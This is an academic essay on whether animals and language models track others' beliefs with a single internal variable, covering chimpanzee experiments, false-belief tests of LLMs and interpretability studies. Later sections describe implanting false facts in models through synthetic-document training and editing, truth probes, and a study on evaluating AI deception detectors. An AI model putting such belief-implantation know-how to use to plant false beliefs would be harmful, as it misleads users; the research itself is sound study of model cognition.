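The argument starts from a concession to behaviorism. B. F. Skinner held that information about an animal's inner states might clarify the relation between a stimulus and a response but could not alter it. If one stimulus leads to one response, Skinner is right. The observed frequencies can be the same whether there is nothing in between, a belief about behavior, or a belief about behavior followed by a belief about minds, so the data can't distinguish these causal chains, as Sober notes in the 2018 summary. But if one stimulus leads to two responses,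 a model in which both depend on a shared inner state can predict different frequencies from a model in which each depends on the stimulus separately.

Sober took the two responses from experiments by Melis and colleagues. In one, chimpanzees chose between an opaque tunnel and a transparent one. In the other, they could steal food through a noisy trapdoor or a silent one, and Andrews (2016) reports in *Snipping or Editing?* that they overwhelmingly chose the silent one. Sober proposed giving the same chimpanzee both choices in quick succession.

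A chimpanzee that thinks about what the person can see in the tunnel task should be more likely to think, a moment later, about what the person can hear in the trapdoor task. So her two choices should be correlated even though the tunnels and trapdoors are the same on every trial. A behavior-reader has learned unconnected rules about opaque surfaces and silence, so once we know the stimuli, her choice of tunnel should not help us predict her choice of trapdoor.

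Suppose, as an invented example, that on half the trials a chimpanzee thinks the person might notice her. When she thinks this, she picks the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor with probability 0.9 each. When she doesn't, each probability is 0.1. Within each kind of trial, the two choices are independent. Over all the trials, the probability that she makes both stealthy choices is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

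| | Silent trapdoor | Noisy trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque tunnel | 41% | 9% |
| Transparent tunnel | 9% | 41% |

Each stealthy choice happens on half the trials, but a chimpanzee that has just used the opaque tunnel has an 82% chance of using the silent trapdoor. If the two choices were independent, that chance would be 50%, and every entry in the table would be 25%.

This improves on counting links or parameters because the two hypotheses now make different predictions about something an experimenter can record. Whiten similarly asked for several different outputs from the same state. Sober adds that the outputs should vary together while the inputs stay the same.

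### When the correlation disappears

The two choices are correlated in this example because the thought is present only some of the time. If the situation always produced the thought, as Sober assumed in 2009, the chimpanzee would make each stealthy choice 90% of the time and both 81% of the time, just as if the choices were independent. The thought would still cause both responses, but they would not be correlated.

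| How often the thought occurs | Each stealthy choice | Both | Both, if independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of trials | 50% | 41% | 25% | 16 points |
| 90% of trials | 82% | 73% | 67.2% | 5.8 points |
| Every trial | 90% | 81% | 81% | 0 |

In general, if the thought occurs with probability r and changes the chance of each response from y to x, the difference is r(1 − r)(x − y)². It is largest when r is one half and is zero when r is 0 or 1.

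Sober's parameter count therefore assumes that the situation determines what the chimpanzee believes, while his correlation test works only if the belief can vary within the same situation. He adopted the first assumption only to make the parameters estimable, so he doesn't contradict himself. But a researcher who takes that assumption literally must expect the test to find no correlation, even in a perfect mindreader.

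A correlation would also be hard to detect in practice, because Melis's chimpanzees were already good at both tasks, which leaves little variation to correlate. If a chimpanzee makes each stealthy choice 95% of the time, she will make both on about 90% of trials if they are independent and on 95% if they are perfectly correlated. A few dozen trials could easily fail to reveal that difference, so finding no correlation at such high success rates would not count for much against mindreading. Experimenters would do better with tasks that chimpanzees get right only about half the time, or with animals that vary more.

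Finding one would not show that the chimpanzee was thinking about the person, because she may be alert on some trials and distracted on others. If she follows both of her separate rules when alert and neither when distracted, she could produce the table with 41% in two corners without any such thought. Changes in hunger, boldness or fear of the experimenter might produce the same pattern.

Research on children suggests a way to check. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children begin sorting objects into categories at about 18 months, when they also start asking for the names of everything. At around the same age, they begin to solve problems about hidden objects and to say "gone" when something disappears. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff found that changes were correlated within each of these pairs but not between them. A general improvement in memory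 or attention is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should have affected all four abilities together.

The chimpanzee experiment could use a similar comparison. Experimenters could add a third choice after the tunnels and before the trapdoors. It would take just as much attention but have nothing to do with being noticed, such as remembering which cup contains the larger piece of food. If alertness explains the correlation, all three choices should be correlated. If the thought that the person might notice explains it, only the two stealthy choices should be correlated, apart from any correlation that alertness produces among all three.

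### A behavior-reader with a concept of detection

Even a correlation confined to stealthy choices would not satisfy Andrews. She argues that Sober's behavior-reader is more fragmented than the one Povinelli and Vonk described, which can connect different regularities. An animal that connects them needs a nonmental concept that covers both seeing and hearing, and Andrews suggests *detection*. To detect something is just to respond to its presence or absence, so litmus paper can detect acid without having a mind.

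A chimpanzee could have learned that she got food when she hid behind a rock or suppressed her usual food call. She might group these as occasions when others did not detect her. In the experiment she would then choose the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor for the same reason, so the two choices would be correlated. Andrews notes that Sober himself saw that the models are empirically indistinguishable if the behavior-reader's two beliefs are connected as the mindreader's are.

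Andrews also argues that only experience of patterns in others' behavior could explain why the mindreader connects what people see with what they hear, and the behavior-reader has had that experience too. But if simulation theorists are right, a chimpanzee could connect sights and sounds from its own experience of noticing things because of both, without having learned how they affect others.

Still, the objection succeeds against the test as Sober designed it. It is Lurz's twin again. Like the parameter count, the correlation test can't rule it out, because both tests are sensitive to whether there is a single variable but not to what that variable represents. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes more generally between evidence that a common cause exists and evidence about its nature.

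However, a skeptic who explains the correlation in Andrews's way, with a concept of detection, may have to call the chimpanzee a mindreader by Penn and Povinelli's standard. In a 2007 passage that Andrews quotes, Penn and Povinelli say that an animal does posit a mental-state variable if it can treat perceptually different behaviors, produced by the same cognitive state, as members of one abstract class. Food behind a barrier and food around a corner at least have some visible geometry in common, which a line of gaze can capture. An opaque tunnel and a silent trapdoor look nothing alike, but they have the same effect on what the person finds out. A chimpanzee with a concept of detection that covers both sight and sound therefore seems to come close to meeting the standard.

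Andrews considered fixing the test by making one of the two tasks harder for a behavior-reader, but she rejected this too. Chimpanzees would learn about one set of goggles by wearing them, and about another by watching people wear them and bump into walls. A mindreader should then apply both lessons to new people, while a behavior-reader should apply only the second. Her earlier objection still applied, because wearing opaque goggles might teach a chimpanzee only that the wearer can't do things.

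She returns at the end to her doubt that the behavioral and mental concepts differ. If some knowledge of behavioral regularities is the same as knowledge of mental states, neither hypothesis has an extra variable, and parsimony is no reason to prefer either. It would also follow that no experiment could show that chimpanzees have the behavioral concept but lack the mental one, a conclusion skeptics are unlikely to accept.

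### Economy for the chimpanzee

Sober uses statistical criteria to compare scientists' models of the chimpanzee. Clatterbuck proposed applying the same criteria to the chimpanzee's own models of other chimpanzees, and argued that this reveals an adaptive advantage of mindreading and provides a response to the logical problem.

A subordinate is also trying to predict new events from limited data. For each separate rule, she has to estimate a rate from experience, such as how often dominants go for food behind a rock. If she has seen only a few cases, her estimate will depend heavily on chance. If she treats several situations as one, she can use all her experience for a single estimate, but she will be wrong if the situations differ.

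To see how large these effects are, suppose there are three situations in which a dominant has not seen the food. The table gives the typical error in a subordinate's estimates, in percentage points, when she estimates the three rates separately and when she pools them.

| Observations of each situation | Dominants' true rates of going for the food | Typical error, separate rules | Typical error, one pooled estimate |
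|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20%, 20%, 20% | 18 | 10 |
| 5 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 18 | 13 |
| 50 | 20%, 20%, 20% | 6 | 3 |
| 50 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 6 | 9 |

With only five observations of each situation, pooling is better even when it ignores real differences, but with fifty, separate rules are better unless the three rates are the same. An animal that has few chances to learn and is beaten for its mistakes would do well to pool.

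This gives Whiten's "economy of representation" a clearer meaning than the number of links did. It also partly answers Heyes, who complained that nobody had explained in what sense mindreading could be simpler *for the animal*. On Clatterbuck's account, a model with fewer parameters is better for the animal because it leads to fewer wrong predictions, whether or not it takes less effort to run.

In a later handbook chapter, *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, Clatterbuck notes that the best candidates for mindreading are large-brained primates and corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens. This suggests that positing intervening variables requires considerable neural and cognitive resources. If so, Whiten's variable reduces the number of observations an animal needs but probably takes more brain tissue. A short-lived animal with a small brain might do better with a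 few crude rules, even though a psychologist would need more parameters to describe them.

The proposal answers the logical problem when the behavior-reader learns each rule separately, but it doesn't obviously do so when she has a single category such as line of gaze or detection. The benefit in the table comes from pooling, and a behavior-reader with such a category can pool the same three situations. Andrews similarly argues that chimpanzees living in groups should have the same learning history on either hypothesis, so neither hypothesis requires more learned connections than the other. A mindreader would have an advantage only if she could use her concept to tell which situations to pool before observing how others behave in them. The earlier argument about missing experience addresses that possibility.

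Clatterbuck also says in the chapter that these considerations show why an intervening variable would be useful but don't provide a way to test for one. The last row of the table does suggest a possible test. There, an animal that pools will keep expecting a rate of about 20% in all three situations, however often it sees dominants behave differently in each, while an animal with separate rules will learn the differences. Experimenters could have trained competitors respond at a different rate in each situation and see whether the subordinate's choices gradually come to differ or stay the same.

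## Whether language models track other people's beliefs with one variable or many cues

The story about Anna's keys is a *false-belief test*, like the one about Maxi's chocolate. A model that predicts Anna will look in the drawer after Ben has moved the keys may represent where she thinks they are. Or it may rely on a rule that people who were away when an object was moved look for it in its old place, much like the rule Povinelli and Vonk proposed for the chimpanzee who meets Mary.

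### Twelve stories about moved objects

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, connected such tests to the dispute about behavior-reading. They wrote 12 new stories in 16 versions each, 192 in all. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while he watches or while he is out of the room. The story ends with either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The model's answer is whichever word, "box" or "basket", it gives the higher probability.

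Every version mentions both places twice, and different places come first and last in different versions. So a model can't succeed by always choosing the place mentioned most recently. This rules out some of what Lurz calls minimal behavior-reading hypotheses, but not the rule about people who were away.

A version of GPT-3, then one of the strongest models, chose correctly in 74.5% of the stories, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored 82.7% after the researchers excluded nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly for failing questions about where the object really was. If the researchers had excluded only the answers that named neither place, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below the model.

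Trott and colleagues discussed the logical problem and did not conclude that GPT-3 attributes beliefs. They recommended Marta Halina's approach, which is to run many experiments with different observable cues. If a model treats closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head as equivalent, that is some evidence that a single state underlies its answers. Their own stories lack this variety, because the character is always somewhere else when the object is moved. With one circumstance and two predictions (what Sean thinks and where he goes), separate rules need two links and an intervening variable needs three.

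### What the word "thinks" does

Two studies from 2026 used the same 192 stories with open-weight models, which anyone can run and examine. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models, of which only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average score was 56.4%, and the best was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's four years earlier. Scores rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Seven further models, most with about 70 billion parameters, all responded to what the character had seen, but the best scored only 73.4%.

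We can infer little from these scores about the strongest commercial models of 2026. Trott and colleagues left those models out because the developers don't disclose enough about how they trained them, and they think it plausible that those models would do better.

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models and found that larger ones did better when the character held a false belief but worse when he had watched the object being moved and knew where it was. The wording of the last sentence also strongly affected the answers. "Sean thinks the book is in the" pushed models toward the old location, while "Sean goes to get the book from the" pushed them toward the new one.

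Their results for four sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public, show this clearly. The table converts their accuracy figures from the end of the first stage of training into the percentage of stories in which the model chose the old location. A model with perfect accuracy would choose it 100% of the time when the character missed the move and 0% when he saw it.

| Parameters | "Goes to get": missed the move | "Goes to get": saw the move | "Thinks": missed the move | "Thinks": saw the move |
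|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The two largest models respond to what the character saw, whether the story ends with where Sean goes or where he thinks the book is. But if one variable represented Sean's belief about the book's location, both endings should give the same place, and often they don't. When Sean has watched the move, the 13-billion-parameter model usually has him go to the new location, yet 81% of the time it has him think the book is in the old one. A single variable for Sean's belief could explain this only if we added a direct link from the word "thinks" to the old location.

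Kouwenhoven and colleagues also produced the effect artificially. They recorded the activations of a further-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs of stories that differed only in the last sentence. They averaged the differences in activations, then added the result to the model's activations while it processed other stories. In stories ending with "goes to get", this raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when he had seen the move. So a contrast associated with one word can change the model's answer while what the character saw stays the same.

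This doesn't show that the models lack a variable for belief, because people do something similar. Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the human answers and found that "thinks" pushed people toward the old location too, about as strongly as in the middle of their range of models. This makes sense because someone who says "Sean thinks the book is in the box" often means that it isn't, since otherwise they would naturally say "knows". But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than those of any of the 41 models.

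### What a model has already read

Fitzpatrick objected to a long list of rules because chimpanzees may never have had the chance to learn them. A language model has had far more opportunity. GPT-3's training data contained more than 200 billion words, which Trott and colleagues put at roughly 2,000 times what a child has heard by the age of ten. Those words surely include many stories about people who come back to find that something has moved, as well as textbook descriptions of the false-belief test. A long list of learned cues is therefore much less implausible for a language model than for a chimpanzee.

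Clatterbuck's argument supports the same conclusion, because pooling situations mainly helps a learner that has seen few examples of each. A language model's training text contains an enormous number of descriptions of people leaving rooms, so treating this as an instance of something more general would help the model little. It would help more in situations that are rare in the training text.

Some failures look like the result of a learned pattern. In a common variant of the test, a character finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label and can't see inside. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), small changes that would presumably be trivial for people could make models fail. For example, in 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered as if the character would believe the label. Fitzpatrick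 had suggested looking for such signs of narrow rules in chimpanzees.

The poor results of the larger OLMo 2 models on stories where the character saw the move may have a similar cause. Stories in this format are usually about someone who is mistaken, and a model that has learned this pattern will predict a mistake even when the character saw the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text and found none of the 192 stories in it. So the models did not memorize the answers, but they could still have learned the pattern from similar stories.

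We can treat a four-year-old's success on the same test as better evidence than a model's, because the child hasn't read thousands of stories about moved objects. We don't have to assume in advance that models can't attribute beliefs. This also gives us a reply to Andrews's complaint that if a behavior rule can always explain away success, even children fail to qualify as mindreaders.

Halina's advice to use many different cues is less helpful for models than for chimpanzees, because the models' training text also contains many different cues. To restore the argument from missing experience, a test must use a way of gaining or losing information that nobody has written about. For example, the story could describe a bell that only people who have eaten a certain berry can hear, and that rings whenever someone moves an object to the left-hand box. A few examples would show berry-eaters going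 straight to the left-hand box after such a move. The model would then have to predict other things about them, such as what they would tell a friend, whether the contents of the right-hand box would surprise them, and whether it would be worth warning them about the move.

A model with a variable for what a character knows could make all these predictions at once from the new cue, while a model with separate rules would have a rule only for the search. At least half of the stories should give the character a true belief, since otherwise a model that always predicts mistakes would pass. Even complete success would be evidence only that the model uses a single variable. That variable might track whether information about the move reached the character, without representing this as a belief.

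The items in such a test also have to stay new to the model. Hu and colleagues point out that companies keep updating their commercial models and may use test items that researchers have sent to the models. The model's score on those items then rises even if the way it works hasn't changed.

### Changing a decoded belief

With language models, researchers can look for the variable directly. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards. In one of the stories they gave it, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only some versions. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed the story. Zhu and colleagues recorded the activations of the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They then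 trained simple classifiers to predict from these activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most carried none about what Noor believed, but the classifier could identify her belief with over 80% accuracy from a group of heads in the middle of the network.

A model's answers may not depend on information that a classifier can extract from its activations, so Zhu and colleagues also pushed the activations in the direction that stood for "Noor believes it, but it is false". This doubled the model's accuracy on false-belief questions, while pushing in random directions changed almost nothing. They then applied the direction they had found with questions about Noor's belief to questions that ask what she will do and to questions that give her action and ask what she believes.

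| Question | False-belief accuracy, before and after | True-belief accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| What does she believe, given what she saw? | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% |
| What will she do, given what she saw? | 30% → 40% | 92% → 90% |
| What does she believe, given what she did? | 22% → 38% | 91% → 73% |

Whiten's argument requires this sort of result, in which one internal direction affects several kinds of prediction. For the last two questions, the borrowed direction also raised false-belief accuracy nearly as much as directions fitted to those questions, which raised it to 41% and 44%.

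But the last column suggests a less interesting explanation. The intervention may make the model more likely to answer that the character is mistaken, whether or not she is. If it multiplied the odds of that answer by about four in every story, false-belief accuracy on the first question would rise from 33% to 66%, and true-belief accuracy would fall from 95% to about 83%, close to the observed 85%. So the direction might represent either what Noor believes or something like "this is a story about a mistake". The intervention by Kouwenhoven and colleagues had a similar effect. A better intervention would change the model's predictions about one character without changing its predictions about another character in the same story.

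### How Llama looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and traced the steps by which a model reaches its answer. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, along with two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

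The network processes the text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers attached to every token. Prakash and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink.
2. It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they sit beside the label "first drink". This links the three together.
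3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their labels to the end of the prompt. Attention heads there look back for a token with matching labels, find "beer", and retrieve the label "first drink".
4. The model uses that label to look back again, and this time retrieves the word "beer" itself.

The evidence for these steps comes from copying activations from one story into another. Suppose a story's question is about Carla's cup and the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of this other story to the same place in the original. When they did this after layer 56, the answer became "tea", so by then those activations carried the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is the first drink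 in the original story but isn't the right answer to either story. This makes sense only if the activations carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. The researchers ran each experiment on 80 pairs of stories.

If the prompt also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should say what Bob believes is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another label at this sentence and later uses it to connect Bob with information about Carla. When they replaced the relevant activations with those from a story in which Bob could see Carla, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They aren't certain what information the label retrieves, though it seems to include Carla's place in the order.

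This evidence is much more detailed than any we have about chimpanzees. It shows that the model doesn't just pick a drink by its position in the text. But several features of the experiment make it weak evidence that the model has a general variable for what others believe.

Steps 1 to 4 have little to do with belief. A model would need the same steps to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", and Prakash and colleagues regard looking back in this way as a general method for recalling information from a text. Only the label for who can see whom is specific to tracking what people know. In these experiments, that label has one kind of input, a sentence stating who can observe whom, and one kind of output, an answer about what someone believes is in a container. With only one of each, counting links gives no reason to posit an intervening variable, although the interventions show directly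 that something in the model mediates between the input and the output.

The prompt also gives the model the rule it needs, that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or observing it, and instructs it to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief. No character in these stories has a false belief. At worst, Bob doesn't know what is in the cup, so he resembles the uninformed dominant in the food competition experiments rather than the misinformed one. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalizes to the stories Zhu and colleagues used, which do include false beliefs. That widens the range of stories, but it doesn't test several different predictions from one state.

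Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered at least 92% of the restaurant questions correctly, but it scored 73.4% on the stories about moved objects in the 2026 study by Trott and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because those stories didn't include instructions about how beliefs form. Still, the gap suggests that either the model doesn't use the procedure reliably on those stories, or other influences, such as the word "thinks", often outweigh it.

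So far, Prakash and colleagues have found a procedure for one kind of story, with parts that the model may well reuse elsewhere. To test whether this procedure includes a variable of the kind Whiten described, researchers could change the label for who can see whom and then ask several questions about the same story. They could ask what Bob will say is in the cup, whether he will be surprised when he drinks from it, and whether he will offer it to someone who wants coffee. They could also vary how Bob finds out what is in the cup, by having him watch, hear about it from Carla, or smell the coffee. If changing one state altered all these answers in the right way, however Bob found out, that would be better evidence for such a variable than any behavioral experiment could provide.

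### Can a model have a theory of mind at all?

Some philosophers, including Justin Tiehen, argue that language models lack a theory of mind. One argument for this conclusion is that the models have no bodies or social lives, so whatever they do in a false-belief test can't be reasoning about minds. Trott and colleagues called this view "axiomatic rejection" in 2022 and observed that no behavioral evidence could count against it. Bodies and social lives may be necessary for *acquiring* a theory of mind, but this needs an argument, and training on text is another possible route. It is even less clear why a system would need a body to represent where Anna thinks her keys are.

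A more promising argument starts from the word "theory". Hu and colleagues describe a classic view on which a person with a theory of mind has a model of how mental states cause actions, and can run it backward to infer what someone probably believes from what she does. A system could pass the usual tests without such a model. Hu and colleagues compare such a system to a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, which passes the mirror test for self-recognition without recognizing itself. Looking up which drink goes with Bob doesn't seem to involve a theory of how minds work either.

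However, people may not meet this standard either. Hu and colleagues note that other accounts of human mindreading rely on simulation, or on a direct route from observable features to mental states. If one of those accounts is right, people attribute beliefs without a theory in the strict sense, and the lack of such a theory in a language model would not show that the model can't attribute beliefs. Training on text also doesn't determine what kind of computation a network will learn. A model of how beliefs lead to actions would help a network predict the next word of a story, and researchers can investigate whether a particular network contains one.

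The questions in Zhu and colleagues' study that ask for a belief given an action are a start, because they require the backward reasoning that the classic view describes. They report that GPT-4 correctly answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story 97% of the time when it had to infer a belief from what the character saw, 79% when it had to predict an action, and 40% when it had to infer a belief from an action. Those results are at least two years old, and current models may do much better. The backward questions are still worth repeating with them, because a rule that predicts an absent character will search in the old place doesn't help when the story describes the search and the question asks for the belief.

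## Whether counting links supports attributing beliefs to a language model

Whether a language model has beliefs of its own is a question about first-order states. Povinelli and Vonk replied to Whiten that a mindreader would need the behavior rules too, but their reply was about second-order states, so it doesn't apply directly here.

For a language model, the rival explanation is that it has learned separate associations, each linking one kind of prompt to one kind of answer. A model might answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, mention Paris in an essay on French politics, and correct a user who thinks the capital is Lyon, because it learned each response separately. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) make a similar claim in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, that models that treat language as a sequence of tokens rely mainly on which words occur together,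 and so fail to form consistent representations of the things the words describe.

A stored fact could replace these associations rather than add to them. The model would still have to recognize that a question is about the French capital and know how to write an essay, but so would a model with separate associations. However, a network could end up with both the stored fact and the associations, because its billions of parameters leave room for a lot of duplication and training rewards it for predicting the next token, not for having few links.

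### Sixteen associations or one stored fact

The easiest beliefs to study are false ones that researchers have implanted, because the model can't have picked them up anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model further training on documents that listed the usual temperature for baking cakes as 450°F (232°C) instead of the correct 350°F (177°C).

Suppose we ask the trained model about cakes in plain English, in reworded English, in Spanish and in Chinese, and each time give it one of four tasks: state the temperature, estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens, write code for a smart oven, or correct a user who says 350°F. Linking each way of asking separately to each task requires 16 links, while linking them all through a single stored fact requires eight. With ten wordings in each of four languages, the totals are 160 and 44.

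The same count applies to changing a model's apparent belief through training. If the model has one stored fact, training only has to change one value, but if it has 16 associations, training has to change all 16 and may miss some.

A single variable allows some unevenness. Spanish questions may bring up the fact less reliably than English ones, and correcting a user may require a stronger belief than answering a question. But if Spanish questions bring up the fact less reliably, this should show in every kind of output. Here are some invented percentages of responses that fit 450°F:

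| Question | Direct answer | Estimate | Code | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Spanish, compatible with one variable | 70% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| Spanish, incompatible with one variable | 30% | 80% | 20% | 60% |

In the last row, switching to Spanish makes the false temperature less common in direct answers and code but more common in estimates and corrections. No single strength of belief could produce both changes, just as no single amount of thirst could fit a row of measurements out of proportion to the others. Sixteen associations could produce either Spanish row.

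The comparison with thirst is imperfect, because dry food makes a rat thirsty, whereas the model gets its belief from training, not from a question about cakes. So researchers could also vary the training, by training one copy of the model on cookbooks that mention 450°F, another on oven manuals, and a third on news stories about bakeries. If the copy trained on cookbooks changed only its recipes and the copy trained on manuals changed only its oven code, each would have learned a separate association.

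### How far an implanted fact reaches

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were conceivable claims about earlier events, or plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

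They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was to put persuasive instructions in the prompt. The second was to use AlphaEdit, which makes a targeted change to the network so that a given subject leads to a new answer. The third was to train the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 synthetic documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, from an imagined world in which the fact was true.

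The tests closely resemble the four outputs in the cake example. For the claim about cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe a commercial bakery's temperature safety rules, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. It also had to identify the error in a text that assumed 450°F, and defend its answers over four turns against another model that argued for the truth. A judge model classified each response as fitting the false version or the true one. Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous responses, which may make the beliefs look more definite than they were.

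Facts from the synthetic documents affected the code, the reasoning about consequences and the estimates, and the model kept most of them through the debate. Facts from the prompt had similar effects, but the model often gave them up when they were challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged, as we would expect if it had altered one association among many.

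The most interesting failure involves the inverse cube law of gravity. A model trained on documents about the law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Two unconnected associations could explain this, but so could one variable, if the model believed the law weakly and defending it required a stronger belief than using it. The request to find something false also implies that the text contains something false, so even a person who half believed the text might pick out its strangest claim. To rule out a single weak belief, researchers would also need to find another wording that led the model to defend the law but not to use it.

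The model may instead store two facts, the old law and the new one, and the task may determine which it uses. Another model, Qwen3-32B, showed some sign of this after training on the cake documents. While reasoning at length about the right temperature, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice before settling on 450°F. So the training hadn't erased the old value. But across six implanted facts, reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, barely changed how often the model's answers fit the false version.

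The model's success on so many tasks would be better evidence for a single variable if the training documents had been narrower. The 40,000 documents spelled out many implications of each fact, so the model could have learned many separate associations, much as a chimpanzee might have learned separate rules from varied experiences. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents produced much better generalization than paraphrases of a single description did. We would expect this if the model learned separate associations, because each type of document would teach its own.

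But someone who believes in a single variable can expect this too. For a network trained repeatedly on one description, memorizing the wording is enough. When the fact appears in thousands of different settings, learning it once may be easier than learning each setting separately, which is Whiten's argument applied to training. The two explanations make different predictions only for tasks unlike anything in the documents. Writing working code for an oven is fairly unlike reading a textbook, so the success there favors a shared state, though not decisively.

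Slocum and colleagues also tested the model with *truth probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. After the model was trained on the documents, the probes classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. This isn't enough to show belief, because facts from the prompt passed the same test and the model readily gave those up. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

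Researchers have no independent record of the model's beliefs against which to check any of these tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that testing whether an implanted belief has taken hold requires essentially the same methods as testing whether an unmodified model has a belief. It also suggests that whether a model holds a belief in every context depends mostly on what the belief is about, and much less on how the model acquired it. If so, the law of gravity would be a bad test case for any method of implanting beliefs.

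A more recent experiment separates learning a fact from learning how to use one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single round of further training on synthetic documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a statement of its fact. Researchers then put a new false fact in the prompt. On some evaluations, the model's responses came close to those of a model trained on that fact alone, and on others they fell short. The model had never been trained on documents about the new fact, so it can't have learned a separate association for each use of that fact. It must have had some general but incomplete way of getting from a stated fact to several uses.

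### Edits that don't reach the consequences

In another group of studies, researchers use an editing method to change one fact in a model, then ask it questions whose answers depend on that fact. To take an invented example, if an edit gives a singer called Ada a new husband, Tom, the model should then name Ada as Tom's wife. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for three editing methods, including one of its own, on 100 edits of well-known facts from the RippleEdits benchmark.

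| What the question tests | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Who is married to (Ada's stage name)? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| A logical consequence | Who is Tom's wife? | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| A further fact about the new answer | Where was Ada's husband born? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| The same fact from another starting point | Who is married to the singer of "Blue River"? | 0% | 0% | 0% |

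The two better methods work equally well when Ada is given another name, but they fail on most questions about consequences. In Whiten's terms, these edits handle variation on the left of the diagram but not on the right. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging category, although here scores were even lower on the questions with another starting point. Three different methods scored exactly zero on those questions, which may be due as much to the questions as to the methods.

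Even the modest successes may overstate how well the editing methods work. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that the answer to about 32% of the benchmark's questions appears word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get those right by copying. Later gains are also hard to interpret. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that beat the next-best method by 9.4% on questions requiring two to four steps. But the methods it compared could also edit the other changed facts in each chain, and changing several links together is not evidence that a change to one link spreads to the others.

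These failures are weaker evidence against a single variable than they seem, because an editing method may act in the wrong place. An edit that acts between a stored fact and one kind of answer will change that answer without changing the fact, just as the drug slows a rat's bar-pressing without affecting its thirst. The results show that these tools mostly change narrow associations, but the model may still have learned its original facts in a more unified form.

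### Many partial rules

Research on how models do arithmetic provides direct evidence for bundles of rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of individual neurons with activations from other problems to find which neurons mattered for the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to explain most of the model's success with any one of the four basic operations.

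Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one simple numerical pattern. One neuron became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. A neuron like this can't pick out 158 by itself, but many can together, because each adds a little to the probability of the right answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

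To check whether the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. It didn't fall to zero because several types of neuron contribute to every answer.

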